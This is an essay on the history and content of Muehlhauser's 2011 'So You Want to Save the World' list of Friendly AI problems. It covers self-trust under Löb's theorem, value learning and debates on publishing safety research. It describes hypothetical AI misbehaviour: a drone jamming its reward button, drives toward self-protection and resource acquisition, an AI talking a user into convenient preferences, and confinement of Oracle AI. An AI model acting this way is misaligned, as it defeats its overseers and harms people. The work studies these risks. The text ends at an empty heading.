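# "So You Want to Save the World": Luke Muehlhauser's 2011–12 list of open problems in Friendly AI

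## How the list came to be written, 2001 to 2011

*So You Want to Save the World* (2011), by Luke Muehlhauser, lists 29 open research questions about how to make very capable artificial intelligence safe. Muehlhauser posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, a few weeks after he became executive director of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. He wrote for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who already thought the problem important and wanted to know what to work on, but had few places to ask. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. At the end of that year, the institute had seven staff.

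### The institute and its ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He soon came to think that such systems might be dangerous, and the institute shifted its focus to the risk. It stayed small. According to notes from early 2011 by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), it spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

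The worry rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing AI takes intelligence, so if machines become better at it than people, they can design better machines, which can design still better ones, and ability might rise very fast and very far. In the institute's old name and in much of the writing of the time, "the Singularity" means roughly this event and what follows it.

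Yudkowsky (2001) introduced the term "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defining it as the production of actions that benefit and do not harm humans, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky also ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, arguing that it would fail once the AI improved. In one of his examples of failure, a machine given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process.

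The usual way to make "goal" precise is a utility function, a rule u that gives every outcome a number. An agent with such a function rates an action a by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P(o | a) is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose one action has an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise yields 0, while another yields 4 for certain. The first scores 5 and the agent takes it. Anything that the function leaves out counts for nothing, and the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in what the function does count. That is the trouble with the Riemann machine.

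So somebody has to choose the function, and in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed having the AI derive it from human wishes. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect together, and it would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. He illustrated the basic idea with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't give him what he wants.

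### From an intern's proposal to a public list

Muehlhauser arrived at the institute as an intern in April 2011. He had been living in Los Angeles and did not think he was special enough to apply, even for an unpaid place, until Louie Helm, then a volunteer, talked him into it. In his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he recalled that one of his first suggestions was for the institute to write a technical document listing the unsolved problems, because people who became persuaded of the danger tended to ask immediately what the research agenda was. A group of visiting fellows had already compiled lists of hundreds of possible sub-problems, but they regarded the lists as half-finished brainstorming, worried about what was safe to release, and published none of them.

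The institute adopted the suggestion in its strategic plan, which Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours that summer helping to write. The first task under the plan's first strategy is to "clarify the open problems" relevant to the institute's mission. The institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer. In September he named five technical problems in an interview, and in November the institute made him executive director.

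A month later, Muehlhauser took up the question again in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), posted on 10 December. A LessWrong user had asked what the institute would tell a mathematician as able as Terence Tao to do if he offered to work full-time for free. Muehlhauser read out the five problems from September, all of which went into the list. One was how an agent that can rewrite its own source code should make decisions. He admitted that nobody had yet written the problems up in technical detail, for lack of researchers and money.

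The next day Michael Anissimov (2011), in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, told supporters about a new website, the annual conference, a planned spin-off for rationality training and research papers. In the most popular comment, a reader asked what the institute was doing about Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied that the main effort was an open-problems document, which would let people around the world work on the sub-problems, not just a handful in Berkeley and Oxford.

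Muehlhauser then posted a draft, "Open Problems Related to the Singularity", for comment. He began with the question researchers kept asking the institute, and conceded that the institute had never published a clear answer. He credited notes by Yudkowsky, staff researcher Carl Shulman, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

The draft most likely dates from the middle of December 2011 and the final version from around Christmas. On 11 December, Muehlhauser was still speaking of the document as future work. GreaterWrong (2011), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has neither post in its archive for 17 to 23 December. The final post was up by 28 December, when a user submitted it to the link-sharing site Hacker News (2011), and MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) includes it among that month's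 articles.

The draft and the final version each contain 29 questions, but Muehlhauser changed some of them. He merged a question about anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe anything) into a broader one about prior beliefs. He dropped a question on whether CEV and Friendly AI are coherent ideas, keeping it only as a doubt in the introduction. He added one question on how to act under uncertainty about morality and another on which problems humans could leave for an AI to solve. The bigger change was the added explanation. Most of the draft's questions are a line or two long, while nearly every question in the final version has a paragraph of explanation with references. One reader called the final version "almost ludicrously well-cited".

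### How Muehlhauser framed the questions

The post opens with a joke Muehlhauser had already tried in the video: superheroes cannot save the world, so mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must. He then wrote that most people can contribute best by giving money to an organisation such as the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and that a banker who donates can do more good than a charity worker or a researcher. This view was common among the "optimal philanthropists" the Singularity Institute was courting. It was also timely, because the institute was in the middle of a winter fundraiser that by mid-January had raised a little over $40,000 and was still $60,000 short.

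Readers who thought they could do research were to spend a few hours on five works first:

- Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), on why people misjudge AI, above all by imagining it as a kind of human, and why its abilities might jump suddenly.
- Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), on what it would take to scan a human brain and run it as software. Several of the 29 questions turn on such "uploads", who might help with the research or might lead to dangerous AI by another road.
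- David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), in which a leading philosopher of mind sets out the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise and considers how one might contain the result.
- Steve Omohundro's *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2011), on why systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.
- Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2011), on an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and on how well one could confine it.

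Together, the five readings cover the danger, a rival technology, the philosophical argument, a theory of how such machines would behave and an alternative to Friendly AI. None is a textbook on the mathematics that a third of the questions require. Someone who read all five would understand why the questions mattered but not how to start working on any of them.

The first of Muehlhauser's three warnings is that defining each problem is part of the problem, since many of them had no precise mathematical statement. He took heart from earlier cases in which someone had turned a vague notion into mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information, Andrey Kolmogorov with complexity, Ray Solomonoff with inductive reasoning, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with rational choice. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

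His second warning was that nobody had a clear picture of the whole field. A Friendly AI might be able to answer some of the questions itself later. Others might be too confused ever to state precisely, and these look just like questions that only need a new insight. Human values might be too muddled for Friendly AI or CEV to make sense, in which case an Oracle might be the better target.

The third warning concerned priorities. Muehlhauser asked whether the few capable researchers should work on controlling AI or on strategy, such as lowering the odds of an arms race, and whether AI was more urgent than engineered viruses. He also asked whether the next ten years would yield more research if the community spent the first seven improving people's rationality and raising money, and only then hired more and better researchers. He left all of this open, and the 29 questions on his list are in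 no order of importance.

Muehlhauser sorted the problems into three groups. Ten are about safe AI architectures, meaning designs that could hold a safe set of goals or that people could securely confine. Seven are about what good goals would be. The other twelve are about strategy, including forecasting, arms races, funding, and dealing with governments. He called the list a "first step" document and thought he had probably stated all of the problems poorly.

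### Dewey's argument, and the step from utility theory

To stand in for the five readings, Muehlhauser quoted a summary by Daniel Dewey, a research associate of the institute. It packs two arguments into two paragraphs. The first concludes that a bad intelligence explosion is what happens by default:

1. Hardware and software are improving, and nothing suggests that people will stop improving them.
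2. Human biology and human biases indicate that we are far below the upper limit on intelligence.
3. Economic arguments indicate that most AIs would act to become more intelligent.
4. So an intelligence explosion is very likely.
5. What people count as good seems too varied to boil down to anything simple, which suggests that value is complex and fragile.
6. So an AI is unlikely to share much of human value unless its makers build that in, at significant cost.
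7. So a bad explosion is the default.

The second argument concludes that a good one is nonetheless likely to be possible:

8. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests that there is some formally stated goal that we most prefer.
9. The CEV thought experiment suggests that we could program a procedure that would generate a good goal.
10. The argument from Gandhi's pill indicates that an AI can improve itself and keep its goals. (Offer Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses, because he does not now want people to die.)
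11. Formal proof is reliable, which suggests that long chains of such self-improvement are possible.
12. So a good explosion is likely possible.

Both halves of the argument have gaps. Steps 1 to 3 cover progress, room to grow and a motive, but include no premise about how much each round of improvement makes the next one easier. If returns diminish quickly, the process could stall, and one commenter objected that a self-improving AI might well stop improving before it reached human level. Step 10 shows that an agent would want to keep its goals, but not that it could check whether a redesigned version of itself would keep them.

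Step 8 is the weakest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a fixed set of outcomes and an agent who chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to those outcomes. In the usual modern statement, they made four assumptions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it finds some gamble between A and C as good as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change that preference (independence). If all four assumptions hold, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

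A commenter under the post could not see how to get from the theorem to a thing we value most, since it applies only once you have specified the decision problem. That seems right, because somebody has to supply the outcomes first, and nobody has a list of all possible futures, let alone a preference between every pair of them. On a more charitable reading, Dewey means that the utility function itself is the "formally stated goal". But then he has assumed completeness over all possible futures, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem is also about a single agent rather than a "we". Three people who each rank three options consistently can still form majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

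Muehlhauser himself raised another objection later on the same page. Under the question of how to derive a utility function from what humans want, he observed that humans do not seem to have coherent utility functions, and cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 reported choices that break the axioms. In one of their problems, 82% of people preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 · u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u(2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function allows both. The two preferences together violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed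 from each side.

Dewey wrote only that the theorem "suggests" a most-preferred goal. A defender could reply that people who saw the inconsistency would correct it. That may be true, but it makes step 8 a claim about what people would want after better reflection. CEV was meant to work that out, so step 8 gives step 9 no independent support. In his second warning, a few lines below Dewey's summary, Muehlhauser also questions whether CEV is a coherent idea.

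## What the list asks about designing an AI and choosing its goals

Muehlhauser's first question about architecture concerns an assumption behind most of the other nine. Steve Omohundro had described "rationally shaped" AI, a system that has beliefs and a utility function and comes as close to maximising expected utility as its limits allow. In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser wrote that an AI's actions are hard to predict if it lacks a utility function or has one that people cannot read. He added that many different designs might come to behave in the same predictable way, or that a new decision theory might let people predict an AI without a readable utility function.

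The doubt was reasonable, because people who can read an AI's goal know what it is aiming at but not how it will get there. Someone could read the goal of Yudkowsky's Riemann machine and not foresee what it would do to the Solar System. But a utility function at least gives researchers something definite to reason about. For instance, they can ask whether an AI that maximises u today will still do so after rewriting itself.

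Omohundro also argued that AI systems would move closer to full rationality as computing power grew, and that rational systems would share certain intermediate goals, whatever their final goals: self-protection, resources, replication, efficiency, self-improvement and keeping their present goals. Muehlhauser asked whether this is true. One commenter saw no reason for a machine to care about its survival, since humans got that instinct from evolution. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct, because a machine that is switched off can't pursue its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make these intermediate goals harmless. Muehlhauser also asked whether people could safely confine a powerful AI, perhaps as an Oracle, although it must affect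 people somehow to be useful.

### Can an agent trust its successor?

The problem of reflective decision theory is how an agent can ensure that changing the way it makes decisions won't lower its expected utility. The agent could test each new version, but every test leaves some chance of a mistake, and the risk accumulates over many rewrites. With an independent 1% risk at every rewrite, an AI that rewrites itself 100 times has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gave this kind of accumulating risk as the reason to look at mathematical proof. If the axioms are true, a long chain of proofs is no less reliable than a short one.

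So take an agent, the parent, that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It works in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. It is thinking of building a cleverer successor, which would also act only on proofs in T. Write Safe(a) for "action a is safe" and □P for "T proves P". The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(a).
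2. So if the successor takes a, then □Safe(a).
3. If □Safe(a), then Safe(a).
4. So if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The parent can check steps 1 and 2 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot establish step 3 for every action, even though that step only expresses trust in the system the parent already uses. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if □P, then P", T also proves P. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) notes that the theorem holds for any system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. So if T proved step 3 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the lethal ones. A trustworthy T can prove step 3 only for actions that it also proves safe directly, which means the parent cannot approve the successor in general.

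The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence. For any such T, we can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then P". Now suppose T also proves "if □P, then P".

1. If T proves L, it proves "if □L, then P", because the two are equivalent. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proofs. Together these give P. T can reproduce this whole argument, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
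2. Combining this with "if □P, then P", T proves "if □L, then P".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can verify that proof, so it proves □L, and from step 2 it gets P.

The parent could try to avoid the problem by working out every action the successor will ever take and proving each one safe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, pointed out that if it could do that, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Or the parent could use a stronger system, with an added axiom that T is trustworthy. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor could only approve one that uses a still weaker system. A commenter under the list noted that an agent starting n levels up can no longer trust a successor after n rewrites. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

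Nobody expects a real AI to reason only by formal proof, and Yudkowsky conceded that the model is very far from realistic. He compared it to a recipe for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a recipe is a long way from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but someone who can't write even that hasn't understood the game. The comparison gives a good reason to study the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the builders of a real self-modifying AI would run into it, and Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison holds.

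### The 5-and-10 problem

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010 because the two leading theories each seemed to fail on a known puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so the theory recommends taking both, and its followers usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it is evidence of. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is inside, so its followers do that and usually get the million.

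Evidential decision theory does worse in Solomon's problem. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly and to lose their thrones to revolts, but the injustice does not cause the revolts. Under this theory, Solomon should give up an unjust act he wants to commit, even though giving it up will not make his throne safer. An agent using timeless decision theory chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. It therefore takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, without treating every correlation as a reason to act.

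To choose this way, an agent has to consider what would follow if its procedure gave an output it does not actually give. This leads to the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It reasons that it always takes the better option, so if it takes the $5, then $5 must be better than $10. It therefore takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, used Löb's theorem to show how an agent can make the same choice without any error in its proof. Suppose the agent knows its own source code, looks for proofs about what it will get if it takes each amount, and acts on what it finds. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

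1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. Then it does get $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning and prove it.
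4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats "if I take $10, I get $0" as information about what it would have gotten by taking the $10.

Step 1 needs an assumption about the agent's search. A reader objected in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that a statement can be provable without the search ever finding the proof. If the agent finds a sensible proof first and acts on it, it takes the $10. The argument therefore shows only that an agent of this kind can go wrong, and that its designer must rule this out.

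The problem was hard to look up at the time. Muehlhauser's list linked to an account by the philosopher Gary Drescher that doesn't use the example of the money, and a reader asked what this meant. Muehlhauser answered with a description by Stuart Armstrong, and added that somebody should write a short paper he could cite instead. Another commenter replied that Armstrong had described a different problem, and set out the faulty reasoning about $5 and $10. Someone asked whether a way round Löb's theorem would solve this too, and a commenter who had not yet found one answered "very likely yes".

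### Goals about the world outside

An agent that reasons well still needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, the agent receives a number called a reward and learns to maximize the total. Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that such an agent's only goal is the reward itself, and that this isn't what people want from it. For example, a delivery drone might earn a point whenever a customer presses a "satisfied" button. If it is clever enough, it could earn more points by jamming the button than by making deliveries.

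Dewey proposed a "value learner", which is uncertain which of many candidate utility functions is right and learns about this from evidence. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P₁(h | past, a) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent will have observed and done, and P₁ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given the evidence in h, and U(h) is the score U gives that history. So the agent scores each possible future using what it would have learned about its goal in that future.

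*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can bring a sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose there is a 60% chance that you want it at work and a 40% chance that you want it at home, and that delivery scores 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Flying straight to work then has an expected score of 0.6, and flying straight home 0.4. If the drone can ask you first, and asking lowers the score by 0.1, it will go to the right place either way and score 0.9. Jamming the button gains it nothing, provided P₂ does not treat a jammed button as evidence of what you want.

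Dewey claimed only that a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The choice of evidence matters because a drone that treats whatever you say as decisive might talk you into wanting the sandwich at whichever place is easier to reach. Muehlhauser's question also asks for a utility function "over the external world", whereas the functions in Dewey's formula score the agent's own observations and actions, and a deceptive observation can look just like a good outcome. Muehlhauser called Dewey's paper only a first step.

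Suppose someone closes that gap and writes a goal about the world itself. They have to write it in terms of some model of the world, and the AI may later find a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so it can no longer use its goal to judge which states are better. One commenter under the list worried that if an AI's goal refers to humans as present-day physics describes them, a discovery might similarly lead it to redefine "human" in a way that leaves people out.

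De Blanc proposed translating the goal. He looked for a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that each new state could take the score of its old counterpart. He chose this map together with one in the other direction, so that each model could use them to reproduce the other's predictions about sensor readings and the effects of actions as closely as possible. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, then finds that it has five. In the best of ten runs, his program matched each new end to the corresponding old end and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

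The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a score of 1 and the third about a half, which may not be what anyone wanted. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires too much computation for large ones, and doesn't solve the problem of the agent with the temperature goal.

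### Predicting the world with limited computing power

An AI with a good goal can still act badly if it is wrong about the world. Muehlhauser therefore asked what prior an agent should have, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. The best candidate he knew was Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data were produced, gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and discards programs that do not fit the data. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit, the shorter one gets 1,024 times as much weight.

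No computer can carry this out in full, so any real agent would need an approximation. The hypotheses are also all computable, so Muehlhauser wanted a version in a more expressive logic that could at least consider time machines, or machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. He added the problem of anthropic bias, which arises because a species will find no extinction in its own past, however common extinctions are. Soares and Fallenstein later stressed that Solomonoff's predictor observes the world from outside, whereas a real AI is part of the world it is trying to predict.

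An agent can also be uncertain about pure logic. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic has enough information to determine whether 8,051 is prime, but may not have done the calculation. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, and once you notice that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, a probability of around 40% seems sensible. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, the only probability it permits is 0. Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of logical uncertainty, because working out the consequences of a plan takes time. Muehlhauser cited several partial solutions and asked for an ideal theory.

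An agent with a good prior and a theory of logical uncertainty still has to calculate probabilities. Bayesian inference (updating probabilities on evidence) may in principle involve every possible combination of the variables, and fifty yes-or-no variables have more than a thousand trillion combinations. Exact inference in general networks of such variables is NP-hard, and so is approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy, which means that no known method for either is fast in every case. Muehlhauser listed the usual workarounds, such as random sampling and solving a similar but simpler problem, and asked what the ideal approximation would be.

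### What should the goals be?

The seven questions about goals concern what the utility function should contain. It can't simply be inferred from people's choices, because no utility function fits the choices that Kahneman and Tversky recorded. Asking people to explain their preferences may not help much either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Before asking them to explain their choice, the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

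Some researchers treat inconsistent choices as random errors around a "true" utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested looking for a utility function in the brain instead. The brain has several systems for valuing things, including one that plans ahead and a cruder one that repeats whatever worked before. If the planning system is consistent on its own, researchers might be able to extract a utility function from it. This is a hypothesis, and even if it is right, people might not endorse everything the planning system values. Muehlhauser also noted in the list that existing methods for extracting preferences covered only narrow areas, such as those relevant to one piece of decision software.

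The alternative he took most seriously was value extrapolation, or working out what people would want under better conditions, as in CEV. It might also resolve conflicts within one person's desires, as in Muehlhauser and Helm's example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. Extrapolation is appealing partly because simpler goals turn out so badly when a powerful machine takes them literally. A machine designed to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one designed to satisfy desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

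Muehlhauser wrote that philosophers had mainly shown that certain ways of extrapolating values fail, and that nobody had a method that might plausibly work. He cited the philosopher David Sobel, who in 1994 criticised the idea that what is good for you is what you would want with full information. Sobel argued that to compare two lives fairly, you would need to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives feel as they do only to a person who has never known the alternatives, so no one could hold both experiences in mind. Muehlhauser and Helm also raised practical doubts, including whether any computer could carry out the extrapolation, and do so without causing harm.

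Muehlhauser also asked whose values to extrapolate. The choice would matter less if everyone's values converged, but he thought it far from clear that they would. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example of convergence, one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and their desires may move closer together once both learn that neither exists. But that disagreement rests on a factual belief, and people who agree on all the facts can still want different things. If values do not converge, somebody has to decide whether to include only humans, whether to include all of them, and what counts as a human. One commenter replied that our extrapolated wishes would settle such questions, but the answer might still depend on whose wishes were extrapolated.

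Muehlhauser also asked whether reason alone might determine how to respond to goals, so that safe goals need not depend on what people happen to want. Drescher attempted such an argument in 2006, but Muehlhauser thought it seemed to fail. Another question was how to add up value in an infinite universe, where the total may be infinite whatever an AI does. He also wondered whether an AI could work out what is morally right and do it, though it might only conclude that our moral concepts are incoherent.

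Muehlhauser also asked how an AI should act under normative uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is correct), in case nobody answers these questions in time. The AI could weight each theory's scores by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose it gives theory A a probability of 70% and theory B 30%. Theory A gives action X a score of 1 and action Y a score of 0, and theory B does the reverse. X then scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.3, so the AI chooses X. Multiplying all of theory B's scores by ten doesn't change its preferences, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, but Y then scores 3 and the AI chooses Y. Dewey's value learner has the same problem, since its designers must put all the candidate utility functions on a common scale before it can add up their scores.

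## The strategy questions, and how the list was used and criticised in 2012 and 2013

The last twelve questions in *So You Want to Save the World* are about what people should do while the technical problems remain unsolved. Much depends on when advanced AI will arrive, but Muehlhauser wrote that nobody had a proven method for long-range technological forecasting. He thought the steady improvement of computer chips might make forecasting a little easier, but neither expert surveys nor prediction markets had proved reliable.

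Forecasts would help with differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines. Uploads were a hard case because the work needed to create them might first let someone build a dangerous AI modelled on the brain.

Muehlhauser also asked for economic models of uploads and self-improving AI that might predict how fast an intelligence explosion would go and whether one system would gain control. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side in this debate write down a curve for the returns on investing in better thinking, so that the curves could be checked against historical evidence.

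A simple model shows how much depends on the curve. Suppose an AI's ability I grows at a rate proportional to Iᵏ. If k is 1, every doubling of ability takes the same time. If k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability grows without limit in a finite time. If k is ½, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. Dewey's argument does not specify the value of k.

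Two questions concern governments. Muehlhauser expected an arms race once governments saw advanced AI as feasible, and he cited Shulman's 2009 case for developing it under cooperative control. He also warned that governments and companies might fund safety work but could also endanger it, for instance if a government nationalised the research groups. He did not ask what laws governments should pass. One commenter argued that a company or government would probably build the first advanced AI, and that reforming elections and corporate governance was therefore part of the task.

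Five more questions are about how to spend limited money and effort. Two repeat the doubts about priorities from Muehlhauser's introduction. In the other three, he asked how to attract funding, where donors should give, and how far anyone could raise the "sanity waterline" (the general level of rationality) and how much that would help. The institute had a stake in the answers because it promoted rationality training and depended on donations.

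Muehlhauser also asked which problems people could leave to an AI, and whether an AI could do the philosophy of Friendly AI before it took over the world. If it could, the list would be much shorter. But people would need a reason to trust the AI's answers, and finding one might require solving some of the same problems first.

### What the April 2012 questions added

Muehlhauser soon announced a thirteenth strategy question, about how to be sure that a team building Friendly AI would be altruistic. The LessWrong post still has only twelve, but the extra one appears in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which opened a series of posts on strategy. On 1 April he added *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), subtitled "Questions We Want Answered", which lists 25 questions, starting with the same thirteen.

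Most of the additions came from a workshop after the institute's 2011 conference. The participants asked how hard it is to create Friendly AI, how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, and how much a Friendly AI team should spend on security. They also asked whether anyone could stabilise the world long enough to do the work slowly. Muehlhauser left out a few of their questions, including whether to do the research on a floating settlement at sea.

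Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, supplied two questions about how to answer strategy questions. He suggested that the people who come up with strategic ideas should not be the ones who decide on the strategy, because people may give too much weight to their own ideas.

Under the first post in the series, a commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute answered most of the questions in a line or two, with almost no argument. The commenter favoured a push for uploads, preferred military development of AI to commercial or academic, and suggested that AI companies own shares in one another to discourage arms races. The commenter also thought that stabilising the world would be very difficult and that there was little useful data on how sudden an intelligence explosion would be.

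### Which problems are safe to publish?

Another strategy question, which open problems are safe to discuss, bears on whether Muehlhauser should have published the list at all. He compared it to a recent debate over whether a scientist should publish work on a virus that could kill half of humanity. He thought AI was a harder case. Most of the architecture work would make both safe and unsafe AI easier to build, especially unsafe AI. But it seemed that nobody could build a Friendly AI without that work, so avoiding it would leave only the unsafe kind.

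A theory of logical uncertainty, for example, would help an AI plan well whatever its goals were, so a team in a hurry could use it and ignore all seven questions about goals. One reader pointed out that people would also have to decide whether to discuss the question of what to discuss, since a public list of forbidden topics would draw attention to those topics.

Muehlhauser's earlier post *Open Problems* had called for clearer definitions of the problems. A commenter replied that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser answered that he hoped not to publish any problem definitions that increased the risk. When the commenter asked whether the institute was giving up its traditional secrecy, Muehlhauser said he wasn't aware of any change in strategy.

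In a comment on the list, a reader asked whether anyone had emailed it to academics such as Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on causal reasoning. The reader suggested several possible reasons why not, including that the institute was unsure whether the problems were safe to discuss. Muehlhauser answered that he wanted to write more precise versions before sending them to leading academics.

In a separate discussion, Dai made the most detailed case against open research. He argued that it's hard to know in advance whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once research is under way. He had begun to worry that decision theory was dangerous, and was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on it. He also argued that safe problems lead to unsafe ones. Someone working on CEV has to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty.

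Muehlhauser agreed with these points and said that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small, closed team. Dai then asked why the institute was publishing a list of open problems. Muehlhauser replied that open work had benefits as well as drawbacks.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, estimated that humanity had about a 5% chance of ever solving Friendly AI if people worked on it before uploads existed, and about 3% if they did not. On this view, the research could be worth doing even if it made disaster more likely in the next few decades. Dai objected that the research might also lead to unsafe AI sooner, before people could try safer routes such as uploads or enhanced human intelligence.

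Nesov gave his figures from memory and did not explain how he had reached them, so they can't settle the matter. He suggested starting the project in the open and closing it later. He argued that a closed project would probably never attract the people it needed without some published theory.

Muehlhauser described what a closed team would require in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post from mid-2012. The team would work mostly on architectures, and this work could become more dangerous if people who cared less about safety got hold of it. Members would therefore need to be trustworthy, and too committed to leave for Google or a hedge fund with what they knew. They would also need the mathematical ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Muehlhauser thought the number of people on Earth who qualified might be very close to zero.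 One commenter noticed that the plan seemed to include only one philosopher, and asked who would catch his mistakes. Mistakes would be especially hard for a closed team to catch, because it couldn't rely on outsiders to check its work.

### The plan for a proper list

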